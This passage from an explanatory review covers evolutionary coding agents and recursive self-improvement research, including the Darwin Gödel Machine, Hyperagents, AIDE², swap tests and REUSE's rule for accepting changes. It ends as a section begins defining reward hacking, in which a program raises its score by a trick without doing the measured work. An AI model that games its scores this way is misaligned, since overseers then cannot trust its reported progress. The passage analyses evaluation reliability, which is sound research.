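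A search's final score gives little information about how many of its steps were useful. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 complete runs of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve, on six mathematical tasks and ten programming contest problems. Each run lasted 100 iterations.

The best program was only a few steps removed from the starting program, with a median of six steps on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming problems. Most of the other proposals led to no improvement. A typical run had one large improvement, followed by a long period with little or no further improvement. In the median run, the best program appeared about three quarters of the way through on mathematics and about halfway through on programming.

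Evolution can still be useful when lines of descent are short, since even three steps can save many attempts. But short lines suggest that most of the budget is spent finding a few good changes, and that a better way of generating changes might help more than a better archive.

About 30% of the lines the searches added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Some of this is harmless, since a common line of code may be useful again in a new program. Still, the systems seem to keep poor track of what they have tried. Independent sampling generates each program without reference to earlier ones, so it can repeat itself even more freely.

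Pelleriti and colleagues also had a language model classify every edit. The most common type was changing numerical settings, but edits that improved efficiency, changed the program's structure or added an outside library were more likely to raise the score. The classifier mostly agreed with people on a sample of 200 edits. It did badly only on outside libraries, so the finding about them is less reliable. If many gains come from changing numbers, an ordinary optimizer could produce some of them without calling a language model each time.

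*Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that concentrated on an area small enough to check completely. The project looked for quantum error-correcting codes, which protect information by spreading it over many physical qubits. Each code was defined by a pair of short polynomials. Language models edited Python programs that generate such pairs, so one edit could apply the same algebraic pattern to codes of many sizes, which a search that alters one code at a time can't do. The project took about 1,650 iterations and $400 of model use, screened some 200,000 candidates and found 465 distinct codes.

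In the first three campaigns, 57% of the polynomial pairs the search found belonged to one simple family. These pairs produced only 12 distinct codes, none of which could correct more than one error. On one grid size, this family contains 5,005 of the roughly 900 billion pairs of three-term polynomials. Once somebody had noticed the pattern, a conventional program could check all 5,005 quickly. The more useful codes came from other families. However, none of the new codes that didn't split into smaller codes beat the best earlier figure of merit for its size.

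More iterations did not always help there either. In the third campaign, the last 275 or so of the 500 iterations produced a single improvement of 1.2%.

### Evolving a scaffold or simply trying again

Scaffolds are harder to compare than packings because an agent's score varies between attempts. An evolved scaffold may also call the model more often, in which case part of its advantage comes from repeated sampling inside the scaffold.

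Gideoni and colleagues tested this on AIME, an American mathematics competition with short numerical answers. With the 2024 questions, they designed scaffolds for GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, in three ways: using ADAS, using ShinkaEvolve, and sampling whole scaffolds independently. On the 2025 questions, the scaffolds from all three methods did worse than a majority vote, which means asking the model the same question five or ten times and taking the most common answer.

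The problem was mainly luck in selecting scaffolds, since each one's score came from only 90 attempts at questions. When Gideoni and colleagues tested the chosen scaffolds ten times instead of three, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold did better than the one from independent sampling with a probability of 0.49, which is effectively no difference. They then retested the most promising scaffolds from independent sampling on more questions before choosing one. The chosen scaffold did about as well as a majority vote of ten, so in this case better testing helped more than a more elaborate search.

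*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test on current coding agents. The test used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents solve through a command line. Every method had a budget of five attempts per task and started with the same scaffold, which gave the model only a command line. The figures are averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

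| Method | Without tests | With tests, solved in at least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the initial scaffold | 68.2% | not applicable |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Evolving one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Revising the scaffold for each task separately | 71.8% | 85.6% |

In the "without tests" column, the model had to choose or improve its answers without knowing whether they were correct. In this setting, evolving a shared scaffold was slightly worse than making no changes. For GPT-5.4, the score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%.

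With tests, the headline gap is much larger, with independent attempts scoring 82.0% and the evolved scaffold 69.7%. But that comparison is rather unfair to evolution, because the first figure counts the best of five attempts and the second counts only one. When both methods are scored on the best of five, evolution trails by three points.

A good scaffold should also be reusable. Making five attempts takes five times as much compute as making one, and this repeats on every new task, while a scaffold needs to be evolved only once. Evolution could therefore do worse than repeated sampling on the original tasks and still be the better choice if the scaffold works on new ones. Wang and colleagues tested this by evolving scaffolds on 45 tasks, using ten more to choose among them, and evaluating them on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Each test task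 is worth about three percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small gain, but there was no sign of a large one.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, gained 30 points on SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues suggest that scores on Terminal-Bench depend little on the scaffold, because a current model with just a command line can already solve most of the tasks it could solve with a better scaffold. In 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with a clumsy file editor, so it had much more to gain from better tools.

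*Harness-Delta Attribution* matches budgets differently, by giving the original scaffold as many model calls per task as the evolved one uses. It doesn't count the search itself toward the evolved scaffold's budget. Over 21 cases with clear gains, extra calls explained an average of 14% of the improvement. On CREATE, a test that rewards large and varied sets of good answers, they explained 49% of the gain for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.8. With a Qwen model, running the original scaffold more often beat the evolved one.

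On SWE-bench Verified, extra calls explained at most 23% of the gain, so most of it didn't come from repeated sampling. The rest didn't necessarily come from better scaffolds, since two of the four that Meta-Harness evolved for SWE-bench did worse than the originals on held-out tasks.

### Where evolution has won

Evolutionary search most clearly beats independent sampling in research on training language models. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) used GPT-5 to propose changes to the training of nanoGPT, a small language model, and tested each proposal by running it. Evolutionary search made 80 proposals per round, using earlier results to guide later ones. It was compared with the best of 80, 160 and 240 independent proposals. Both methods started at about the same level, but evolutionary search was ahead from the second round on.

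This task suits stepwise search because the gains from changes to a training recipe can often add up, as they did in Karpathy's autoresearch run. A single proposal would have to contain many of those changes to match their combined effect. Although the comparison covers only three rounds with one model and matches the number of proposals rather than tokens, it tests evolutionary search directly against independent sampling, and evolutionary search did better.

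AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication tests, described earlier, point the same way, and that task also rewards partial progress.

Wang and colleagues found larger gains in games that take many moves. They tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. Each agent had 2,000 actions per game and started with VISTA, a strong scaffold for such games. One version revised its approach after each attempt but kept the scaffold fixed. Another could also rewrite the scaffold's memory, skills and tools during the game.

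| Model | Fixed scaffold | Memory can change | Whole scaffold can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

The agents wrote tools that compared successive screens, recorded how game states led to one another and marked routes. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100. On five longer games and simulations from the EdgeBench benchmark, the same approach raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4's from 45.9 to 49.8.

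The baseline already learned from its earlier attempts, so these results show the value of a scaffold that can change, but they don't show that it beats independent sampling. The agent also adapted its scaffold to one game at a time, with no population of competing scaffolds. Independent attempts should still do badly on this kind of problem, because each one would have to rediscover rules that can only be learned by acting.

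Even this advantage may shrink as models improve. VISTA's developers report a perfect score on all 25 of these games with Claude Opus 5, which a better scaffold could not raise.

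## Do these systems get better at improving themselves?

Comparisons of search methods measure what a search produces, such as a packing, a training recipe or a scaffold. Recursive self-improvement also requires the improver to get better at producing such things. In most systems the improver can't get better, because people write it and it stays the same for the whole run. A few projects let a model rewrite the improver, and in some of these, researchers have compared the new version with the old one in a swap test, which starts both from the same system with the same budget.

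### STOP: an improver applied to itself

In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced a simple early example, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP). Its improver is a short Python program that takes a solution and a scoring function, and can call a language model. People wrote the first version, which uses ordinary repeated sampling by asking the model for several improved solutions and returning the one with the best score.

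The improver is itself a piece of code, so it can work on itself if there is a way to score improvers. STOP scores an improver $I$ by the quality of the solutions it produces on a set $D$ of tasks, each with a scoring function $u$ and a starting solution $s$:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,s) \in D} \mathbb{E}\big[u(I(u, s))\big].$$

In each round, the current improver receives its own code as the solution to improve, with $\hat{u}$ as the scoring function:

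$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1}).$$

GPT-4 replaced the repeated sampling with more elaborate methods, including beam search, simulated annealing and genetic algorithms. Genetic algorithms are a form of evolutionary search, which the original improver did not use. Chen and colleagues note that STOP tests the improver from each round on the same held-out tasks and initial solutions, which makes it a swap test. The rewritten improver did better than the original with GPT-4 but worse with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, two weaker models.

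A loop that keeps the best-scoring improver can still end up with a worse one. One likely reason is that each score comes from a small number of tasks, so an improver can get the top score by luck. Luck matters more with a weak model, because it proposes few real improvements. Optimists can reasonably reply that current models are far stronger than GPT-4 was in 2023. Still, the result shows that the same self-improvement loop can help or harm depending on the model.

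STOP also shows why testing improvers takes so much compute. Suppose an improver makes ten model calls per task, and $D$ contains five tasks. Scoring that improver once takes 50 calls, and choosing among ten candidate improvers takes 500. The compute needed rises quickly when each task is a software project instead of a small puzzle.

### Good agents can have poor descendants

STOP's improver is a separate program, so researchers can easily give two versions the same starting point. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the code that solves tasks also writes the next agent, and the search treats a high benchmark score as a sign that an agent is good at both. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is based on the finding that some high-scoring agents produced weaker descendants than some lower-scoring agents did.

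A benchmark score measures only the immediate effect of a change to a scaffold. For example, a scaffold might solve a few more tasks by adding a long list of special cases that makes its code harder to edit. Another might add a logging tool that solves no extra tasks but helps later agents find their mistakes.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Ideally, the search would know how good the best member of an agent's clade will eventually be. Wang and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, knowing this value would be enough to imitate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Since the search can't see the future, it uses the success rate of the clade so far:

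$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\sum_{b \in C(a)} \text{tasks solved by } b}{\sum_{b \in C(a)} \text{tasks attempted by } b}.$$

Here $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$, and CMP stands for clade metaproductivity. In this made-up example, each agent has two children, and every agent has attempted 60 tasks:

| | Agent's own score | Each child's score | Clade success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 of 60 (50%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 66 of 180 (37%) |
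| Agent B | 24 of 60 (40%) | 33 of 60 (55%) | 90 of 180 (50%) |

The clade measure favours B, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would favour A by almost two to one, because it depends on an agent's own score and number of children but not on how well those children did.

On SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine outperformed both the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA while using less processor time. It also used GPT-5 mini to evolve an agent that, when run on GPT-5, matched the best officially checked results of hand-built agents on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software issues. Its gains didn't always carry over to other tasks, as the later comparison by Liu and colleagues showed on SWE-bench Pro.

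The clade measure guides the search better than an agent's own score, but it doesn't isolate an agent's skill at improving agents. B's children may do well because B edits code skilfully, or because they inherited a sound design that almost any editor could have built on. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to have different improvers work on the same agent.

### Hyperagents: making the improver editable

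*Hyperagents* (November 2026 revision) describes agents that can edit the diagnosis step that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the assigned work, and an improver, which edits the program. The improver can therefore rewrite itself as well as the task agent.

The initial hyperagent is simple. Its task agent makes one call to a frozen model and returns the answer. Its improver can run shell commands and edit files. The improver receives the location of the code, the earlier results and the number of iterations left, and its instructions allow it to change any part of the code. The search keeps an archive and chooses parents by a fixed rule, much as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

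The researchers ran each method five times and report medians. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 34.0%, and on the full benchmark it rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. The Darwin Gödel Machine had gained about as much. Making the improver editable therefore brought no visible advantage in coding, perhaps because solving the tasks already requires much of the same skill as self-editing.

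The two other tasks in the main experiment have less in common with editing an agent. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. In robot reward design, it writes the reward formula used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The search used a walking task, but in the final test the agent had to write a formula that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. Each run lasted 100 iterations and covered both tasks together.

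| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.710 | 0.372 |

On both tasks, the full system did significantly better than the version with a fixed improver. *Hyperagents* uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired results. With five pairs of runs, an exact one-sided test can give $p < 0.05$ only if the full system wins all five, which would happen with probability $1/2^5$, or about 0.03, if the two versions performed equally well. Five runs are therefore enough to detect a consistent advantage, but they provide much less information about its size.

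The editable improver's lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not significant. The improver replaced the manual work of adapting the older system to each task, but it is unclear whether its adaptations were better.

The improvers also changed in ways that a person can understand. One wrote a performance tracker that records scores and compares recent generations with earlier ones. Another addition was a memory that stores conclusions and plans. According to one entry, accuracy on paper review had fallen from 61% to 52% after a change that made the agent accept 94% of papers. A later entry described a new prompt with clearer grounds for rejection. Both features could help an improver on almost any task, not just paper review or robot training.

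### Moving an improver to a new task

The researchers tested whether such changes are useful elsewhere by moving evolved hyperagents to a task that was not used in the earlier runs. The task was to grade solutions to math problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, with expert grades as the standard.

They measured an improver's ability with a quantity called improvement@k, or imp@k. Improver $M$ starts with task agent $A$ and may produce up to $k$ new task agents. If $A_k^*$ is the one with the best score on a validation set, and $s_{\text{test}}$ is the score on separate test tasks, then

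$$\text{imp@}k(M, A) = s_{\text{test}}(A_k^*) - s_{\text{test}}(A).$$

The improver stays fixed during this test. Using a validation set to pick the winner prevents a lucky test score from inflating the result.

From each earlier run, the researchers chose the hyperagent whose descendants had improved on it the most, discounting gains that took many generations. Like the clade measure, this method judges an agent by its descendants. They then transferred the whole hyperagent, only its improver, or only its task agent.

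| Improver | Starting task agent | imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Initial | Transferred | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Transferred | Initial | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Transferred | Transferred | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

The third row is the most important result. Both improvers started from the same simple task agent and had 50 iterations, but only the evolved one made much progress in a typical run. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had an imp@50 of 0.0 on the same task, so their earlier gains did not include a transferable ability to improve agents.

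Chen and colleagues, whose census of studies closed in October 2026, did not count the *Hyperagents* transfer experiment as a swap test because it transferred the task agent along with the improver. That objection does not apply to the result for the improver alone. The budgets allow the same number of iterations, but an improver with a large memory may use more tokens per iteration.

*Hyperagents* notes that its initial task agent scored 0.0 on both math grading and paper review because its answers were in the wrong format. This makes the size of the gain hard to interpret, since the initial scores don't measure how well the underlying model can do these tasks. Part of the early improvement was learning to submit answers in the right format.

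This also affects the comparison between improvers. In most runs, the initial improver apparently failed to find and fix the formatting problem in 50 attempts, while the evolved one succeeded. Doing so is a useful skill, but a much narrower one than a jump from 0.0 to 0.62 suggests. A more informative baseline would be the same single model call with its output in the correct format.

The advantage also largely disappeared in longer runs in which the improver could keep changing. After 200 iterations, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. The transferred skills may mostly save time, since a new hyperagent can develop similar ones within the run.

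In another experiment, the researchers combined an evolved improver with ProofAutoGrader, a good hand-built grading agent that had no formatting problem to fix. Accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1% after 200 iterations, although the average grading error hardly changed. This result is a more realistic indication of what an evolved improver can add to a competent system.

*Hyperagents* provides evidence that a model can write an improver that is better than a very basic one, and that the new improver can help on a different kind of task. The paper doesn't claim that improvement accelerates. Its experiments use frozen models, fixed tasks and fixed evaluation rules, and the main ones also fix how the search chooses parents.

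### AIDE²: agents that do research on agents

The initial improver in *Hyperagents* left plenty of room for improvement. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, set a harder test, with an improver that engineers at the company Weco AI had developed over two years. Their system, AIDE², has two loops:

- In the inner loop, a research agent edits code for a particular task, such as training a model. It sees the results of its experiments and works until it has spent a fixed amount of money.
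- In the outer loop, another agent edits the research agent's code. It reads earlier versions and their grades, then proposes a change to the best version so far.

The research agent picks one solution for each task, and the system scores it on private data that the agent never sees. If the private scores on $n$ tasks are $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, the agent's grade is

$$G = \frac{p_1 + \cdots + p_n}{n}.$$

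The system runs each task several times and averages the results. A new agent replaces the current one only if its grade is higher. Because the budget per task is fixed, an agent can't get a higher grade by spending more.

The tasks in AIDE² include training machine-learning models, designing heuristics for difficult optimization problems, and improving the scaffolds of other agents. The last is unusually close to self-improvement, since the outer loop also improves an agent's scaffold. A good grade in AIDE² should therefore be a better sign of skill at making improvements than a score for fixing software bugs, though still an indirect one.

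The main run lasted eight days and covered the initial agent and 99 proposed rewrites. Seven rewrites beat the best grade so far, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, raising it from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's human-engineered agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two more runs yielded two and four accepted rewrites, respectively.

Seven acceptances are weak evidence of real gains. Chen and colleagues calculated that a loop whose proposals never help would still accept an average of 4.2 out of 99 by luck, and would accept seven or more about 11% of the time. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03 would also raise the best grade by 0.075 on average. This doesn't mean that the gains were luck, since real errors aren't fully independent and repeated runs reduce them, but evidence that they were real has to come from other tests.

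Srikanth and colleagues supply it with four benchmarks that had no influence on the run. They compared the initial agent, the agents from steps 47 and 85, and the human-engineered agent:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Size of the test | Better evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Solves optimization problems from programming contests | 10 tasks, 10 runs each | Step 85 |
| MLE-Bench | Builds models for data-science competitions | 22 tasks, 3 runs each | Step 47 |
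| FML-Bench | Improves code from machine-learning research | 18 tasks, 3 runs each | Step 85 |
| WeatherBench 2 | Improves a physics-based weather model | 1 task, 3 runs | Step 47 |

Both evolved agents beat the initial agent on all four benchmarks, and the step-85 agent also matched or beat the human-engineered one on each. On weather forecasting, the benchmark least like the tasks used in the search, both evolved agents found the same kind of numerical improvement in every run. The initial agent and the human-engineered one each found a comparable solution at most once in three runs. Still, the step-85 agent did not beat its own ancestor on every benchmark, so a higher grade did not always mean a better agent.

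### What the rewrites changed

The initial agent always works on the solution with the highest score. The step-85 agent chooses among five strategies, including cautious edits, aggressive rewrites and combinations of several models. It usually chooses by a rule that favours strategies that have done well or that it has rarely tried. Every five steps, it takes the best solution so far and tries a different strategy on it. This keeps the search from refining one approach for too long, while still building on what already works.

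The initial agent also put its entire history into each prompt, so its prompts kept growing. The evolved agent used short summaries and added a few recent error messages only if at least 15% of its solutions had failed. On two benchmarks, its typical prompt was about 50 times shorter. With a fixed budget, shorter prompts leave more money for experiments.

Not every addition was useful. One new rule lowers the scores of solutions that lie far from the median of the best ones, to avoid picking a lucky result. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the held-out runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose. They also say the evolved agents are hard to interpret and may contain other leftover code that does nothing. This could become a problem in long runs, because each new version has to work with the code it inherits.

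All these gains came from one unchanged improver, the company's human-engineered agent, which drove the outer loop throughout the main run. The evolved agents worked only on the inner tasks. The improver also used Claude Opus 4.7, a much more expensive model than the research agents' Gemini 3 Flash. The run therefore shows that a good improver can build a better research agent, but not that the improver itself got better.

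### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues tested the improver separately by having the step-47 agent run the outer loop. They call this the ignition test because they think self-improvement can accelerate only if an evolved agent is better at improving agents than the agent that built it. Three runs used the step-47 agent as the improver, and three used the human-engineered agent. All six started from the step-47 research agent and lasted 50 steps.

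The average final grade was 0.780 with the evolved improver and 0.782 with the human-engineered one. The evolved improver reached its final range after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other, so it may need fewer attempts. But Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because each improver had only three runs, which varied considerably.

Detecting a small difference between improvers takes many runs. Suppose that final grades vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that the evolved improver is truly better by 0.005. Each improver would need about 63 runs to meet the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. A run of 50 steps takes four days at the pace of the main run, so all 126 runs would take about 500 days if done one after another.

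The test may also have left too little room for improvement to separate the two. The main run ended at 0.778, and both sets of new runs finished within 0.004 of that. If 0.78 is close to the best that scaffold changes can achieve on these tasks with this model, a good improver and an excellent one would reach about the same score. Starting from a weaker research agent or using harder tasks might reveal a difference.

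The ignition test also does not show whether the evolved agent is better at improving agents than the initial agent it descends from. That initial agent, a stripped-down version of an older agent, was never run in the outer loop. If it would have done clearly worse there than the human-engineered agent, then the evolved agent made real progress by matching the human-engineered one. If it would have done just as well, the rewrites improved research on the inner tasks but not the ability to redesign agents. Running the initial agent in the outer loop would help distinguish these possibilities.

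### Four matched swap tests among 26 claims

AIDE² is unusual in testing its improver at all. Chen and colleagues searched arXiv, the main repository for AI preprints, for papers that use the term "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. Of the 90 eligible studies that describe their own system this way, 26 claim a better improver. A coder who had not seen the first round of codes then classified the comparison in each study:

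| Comparison | Studies | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later improver, same start, matched budget | 4 | Applies only to the starting points tested |
| Earlier and later improver, same start, budget not clearly matched | 3 | The later improver may have spent more |
| Improver that can change against a frozen one | 7 | The two runs go through different systems |
| Another comparison, such as a different method | 9 | Does not separate the later improver from the earlier one |
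| None | 3 | No evidence about the improver |

The proposed method did better in 22 of the 23 studies with a comparison, but most of those results don't show whether the systems get better at improving themselves. In one ablation of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the initial agent makes every edit. It is the same type of test as the seven ablations with a frozen improver, and it shows the value of letting the improver change over a whole run.

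Chen and colleagues prove that running the loop more times can't fix this if each system always comes with its own improver. More runs would measure the same pairs more precisely, but they wouldn't show how a different improver does on the same system.

Four studies did supply it, including STOP and *MetaRSI / RSI2*. In the latter, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) start from the same complaint about earlier work, arguing that the improvement procedure is almost always a fixed program that improves the system but is not itself improved.

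MetaRSI can create training data from the agent's own experience, edit the scaffold, or train the model. These changes can build on one another. For example, the system might add instructions to the scaffold, collect the successful attempts that result, train the model on them, and then remove the instructions. The agent keeps the skill without needing a longer prompt each time.

A scheduling agent chooses the order of the three kinds of change and rewrites the procedures that propose them. After each round of improvement, a higher-level agent revises the scheduling policy. The model being improved fills all these roles, so the gains can't come from a stronger outside model.

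Chen and colleagues report a swap test in which the original and updated versions of the improver each worked on a copy of the same released system. With the same budget, the original improver added 4.9 points on separate test data and the updated one added 7.2, almost 50% more. This is direct evidence that the improver got better, though it comes from a single starting system. Because MetaRSI also trains the model, the result doesn't show how much rewriting code around a frozen model would achieve alone.

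The other two studies also favour the later improver. Sivia, a system that learns to draw, used both its initial and its learned update procedures to revise the same skill from the same findings. MASS, a multi-agent system, used two generations of its model to improve workflows for the same tasks.

| System | Improvers compared | Common starting point | Result for the later improver |
|---|---|---|---|
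| STOP | Original and self-rewritten programs | Same tasks and initial solutions | Better with GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral |
| MetaRSI | Original and updated improvers | Two copies of one released system | Better, 7.2 points against 4.9 |
| Sivia | Initial and learned updaters | Same skill and findings | Better |
| MASS | Models of generations 0 and 1 | Same tasks | Better |

The MASS result needs the most caution because one model acts as the agent, the evaluator and the optimizer. Its gains came from tasks graded by language models, while results on two benchmarks with executable tests were flat. One of the two outside judges had also generated the synthetic tasks. A swap test with identical starting points would still depend on a trustworthy grader.

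Three clear successes and one mixed result don't mean that later improvers usually win, because the table includes only studies that claim a better improver, and researchers whose swap test fails have little reason to make that claim. AIDE², for example, isn't among the 26. Two other studies in the census ran matched swap tests without claiming a better improver. The search also missed work that doesn't use the term "recursive self-improvement", so there may be more such tests.

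Matched swap tests are still rare in better-known work. Chen and colleagues applied the same criteria to 20 representative studies taken from an earlier survey. Eight claimed a better improver, but only STOP had run a matched swap test. The improver-only experiment in the revised *Hyperagents* would arguably be a second.

The successful tests also cover a limited range of work. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that most self-improving systems operate where a machine can easily check the answer, and they test MetaRSI on coding and on science questions with fixed answers. Of the 55 working improvement loops they found across 22 fields, 53 relied on automatic tests, simulations or the reproduction of a reported result. An improver that has learned to use frequent, reliable scores might be much less effective in fields like history or economics, where experts have to judge the work.

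All four matched tests compare an improver with its own predecessor, so a weak starting version makes success more likely. Engineers deciding whether to let these systems design agents would learn more from a comparison with the best improver that people can build. AIDE² made that comparison, and its evolved improver did about as well as the human-engineered one.

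## Can automatic scoring be trusted to guide the search?

Archives, parent selection and swap tests all depend on higher scores usually meaning better programs. This is nearly always true for circle packings. But for coding agents, research agents and anything a language model grades, a score can also rise because of luck, a trick that gets around the test, or a grader that gives high marks to work that only looks good.

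### The best of 80 equal agents

Suppose a search produces 80 agents, each of which would solve 40% of all possible tasks, and tests each one on 50 tasks. An agent's score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{50}} \approx 0.069,$$

or about 7 points. The highest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the best agent will score about 57%, or 17 points better than it is. On new tasks, it would fall back to about 40%.

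Larger tests reduce the error slowly. With 500 tasks, the best agent's score would still be about 5 points too high. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's price of $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks, testing 80 agents on 500 tasks each would cost about $233,000.

The example overstates the problem for many real searches, because agents that take the same test tend to solve the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones. Suppose every agent always solves 10 of the 50 tasks, never solves another 20, and has an even chance of solving each of the other 20. The average is still 40%, but the standard error falls to 4.5 points, and the best agent's score is about 11 points too high. Chen and colleagues point out that perfectly shared errors would produce no false improvements.

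Luck in selecting the best agent may partly explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided its search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The initial agent did about equally well on both, so the 50 tasks weren't simply easier. The 7-point drop is smaller than the 17 points expected from luck among 80 equally able agents, but the real agents differed in ability, and fewer than 80 attempted the 50 tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave those tasks only to agents that had solved more than 40% of a set of ten.

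Luck is one possible cause. Another is that the system's changes suited those tasks in particular, because it had diagnosed failures on them. The sample may also have happened to contain many tasks that better tools help with. Whatever the cause, 30.7% is the better estimate of the agent's ability.

A candidate that wins by chance can also harm the rest of the search. In AIDE², each accepted rewrite becomes the version that later rewrites edit, and Srikanth and colleagues warn that one noisy comparison can derail all later rewrites. An archive limits the damage because the search can return to other branches. Of the 90 studies of recursive self-improvement that Chen and colleagues coded, only 17 use a rule that accounts for noise when accepting changes.

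### A stricter rule for accepting changes

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies false promotions, in which a system replaces its current version with one that is no better. Picking the highest scorer in a round favours lucky candidates, and testing over many rounds creates more chances for a false promotion. If the system reuses the same test set, later candidates build on earlier results, so the search can gradually adapt to that test set's peculiarities. Standard statistical corrections account for the number of tests, but they assume that the candidates don't depend on the test data.

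Their method, REUSE, limits how much information about the evaluation set reaches the search. The search receives only the promotion decisions, which show which candidate was promoted, if any, and never the scores. It still has full access to a separate set of development data, including the kind of detailed logs that Lee and colleagues found useful. The evaluation set can therefore influence the search only through the list of past promotion decisions, and the number of possible lists is finite. With eight candidates per round, there are about 9.4 million possible lists with three promotions in 49 rounds. REUSE divides its allowance for error among all the possible lists.

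When tasks are pass or fail, REUSE looks only at those on which the candidate and the current system differ. If there are $M$ of these and the candidate wins $n_+$, the test calculates the probability of at least $n_+$ heads in $M$ fair coin tosses:

$$\pi = P\!\left(\mathrm{Bin}(M, \tfrac{1}{2}) \ge n_+\right).$$

In round $t$, after $m$ promotions and with $K$ candidates per round, the error allowance for each comparison is

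$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(m+1)(m+2)\binom{t-1}{m}K^{m+1}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of even one false promotion in the whole run. REUSE spends part of $\delta$ on the test, so $\pi$ must fall below that part, and the rest on a guaranteed minimum for the total improvement. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $K = 8$, a candidate that differs from the current system on 100 tasks has to win about two thirds of them in the first round. In round 50, after three promotions, it has to win nearly nine in ten.

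Sun and colleagues tested the method on a search for better programs to classify forest cover. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. The table gives results over 30 runs per method, each with 2,000 evaluation examples. The researchers measured the true gain on a separate set of 50,000 examples.

| Rule for promoting candidates | True gain in accuracy (points) | Promotions per run | False promotions in all runs |
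|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best candidate of each round | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| Population search inspired by AlphaEvolve | 6.72 | 14.3 | 89 |
| Selection in the style of the Darwin Gödel Machine | 3.89 | 6.4 | 34 |
| Standard correction for the number of tests | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

The population search had the highest rate of false promotions of any method, at 20.7%. REUSE made no false promotions and gained about as much as the best alternative.

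But simply taking the best candidate worked just as well in the end, despite 75 false promotions. Most of these promotions were probably small losses that later gains made up for. So REUSE's main benefit here is that each accepted change can be trusted, which matters most when a change is hard to undo or people need to know whether the system is really improving.

The standard correction also made no false promotions, although it ignores the reuse of the test set. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reuse itself did any harm. REUSE probably did better than the standard correction because it is more lenient in early rounds, when large improvements are easier to find. With 10,000 evaluation examples, the standard correction gained 6.90 points, nearly as much as REUSE's 7.19.

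Sun and colleagues see coding agents as a natural next step, but the number of tasks required would be a serious obstacle. Suppose two agents take a test of 50 tasks and get different results on 15. Even in the first round, with eight candidates, the new agent would have to solve 14 of those 15, a gain of 26 percentage points. Few single edits improve an agent that much. Classifying thousands of table rows is cheap, whereas each SWE-bench task cost the Darwin Gödel Machine about $6. Searches over coding agents would need far more tasks or a weaker guarantee.

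### Reward hacking

A program can raise its score without doing what the score is meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. Retesting the program doesn't help, because the same trick raises the score each time.

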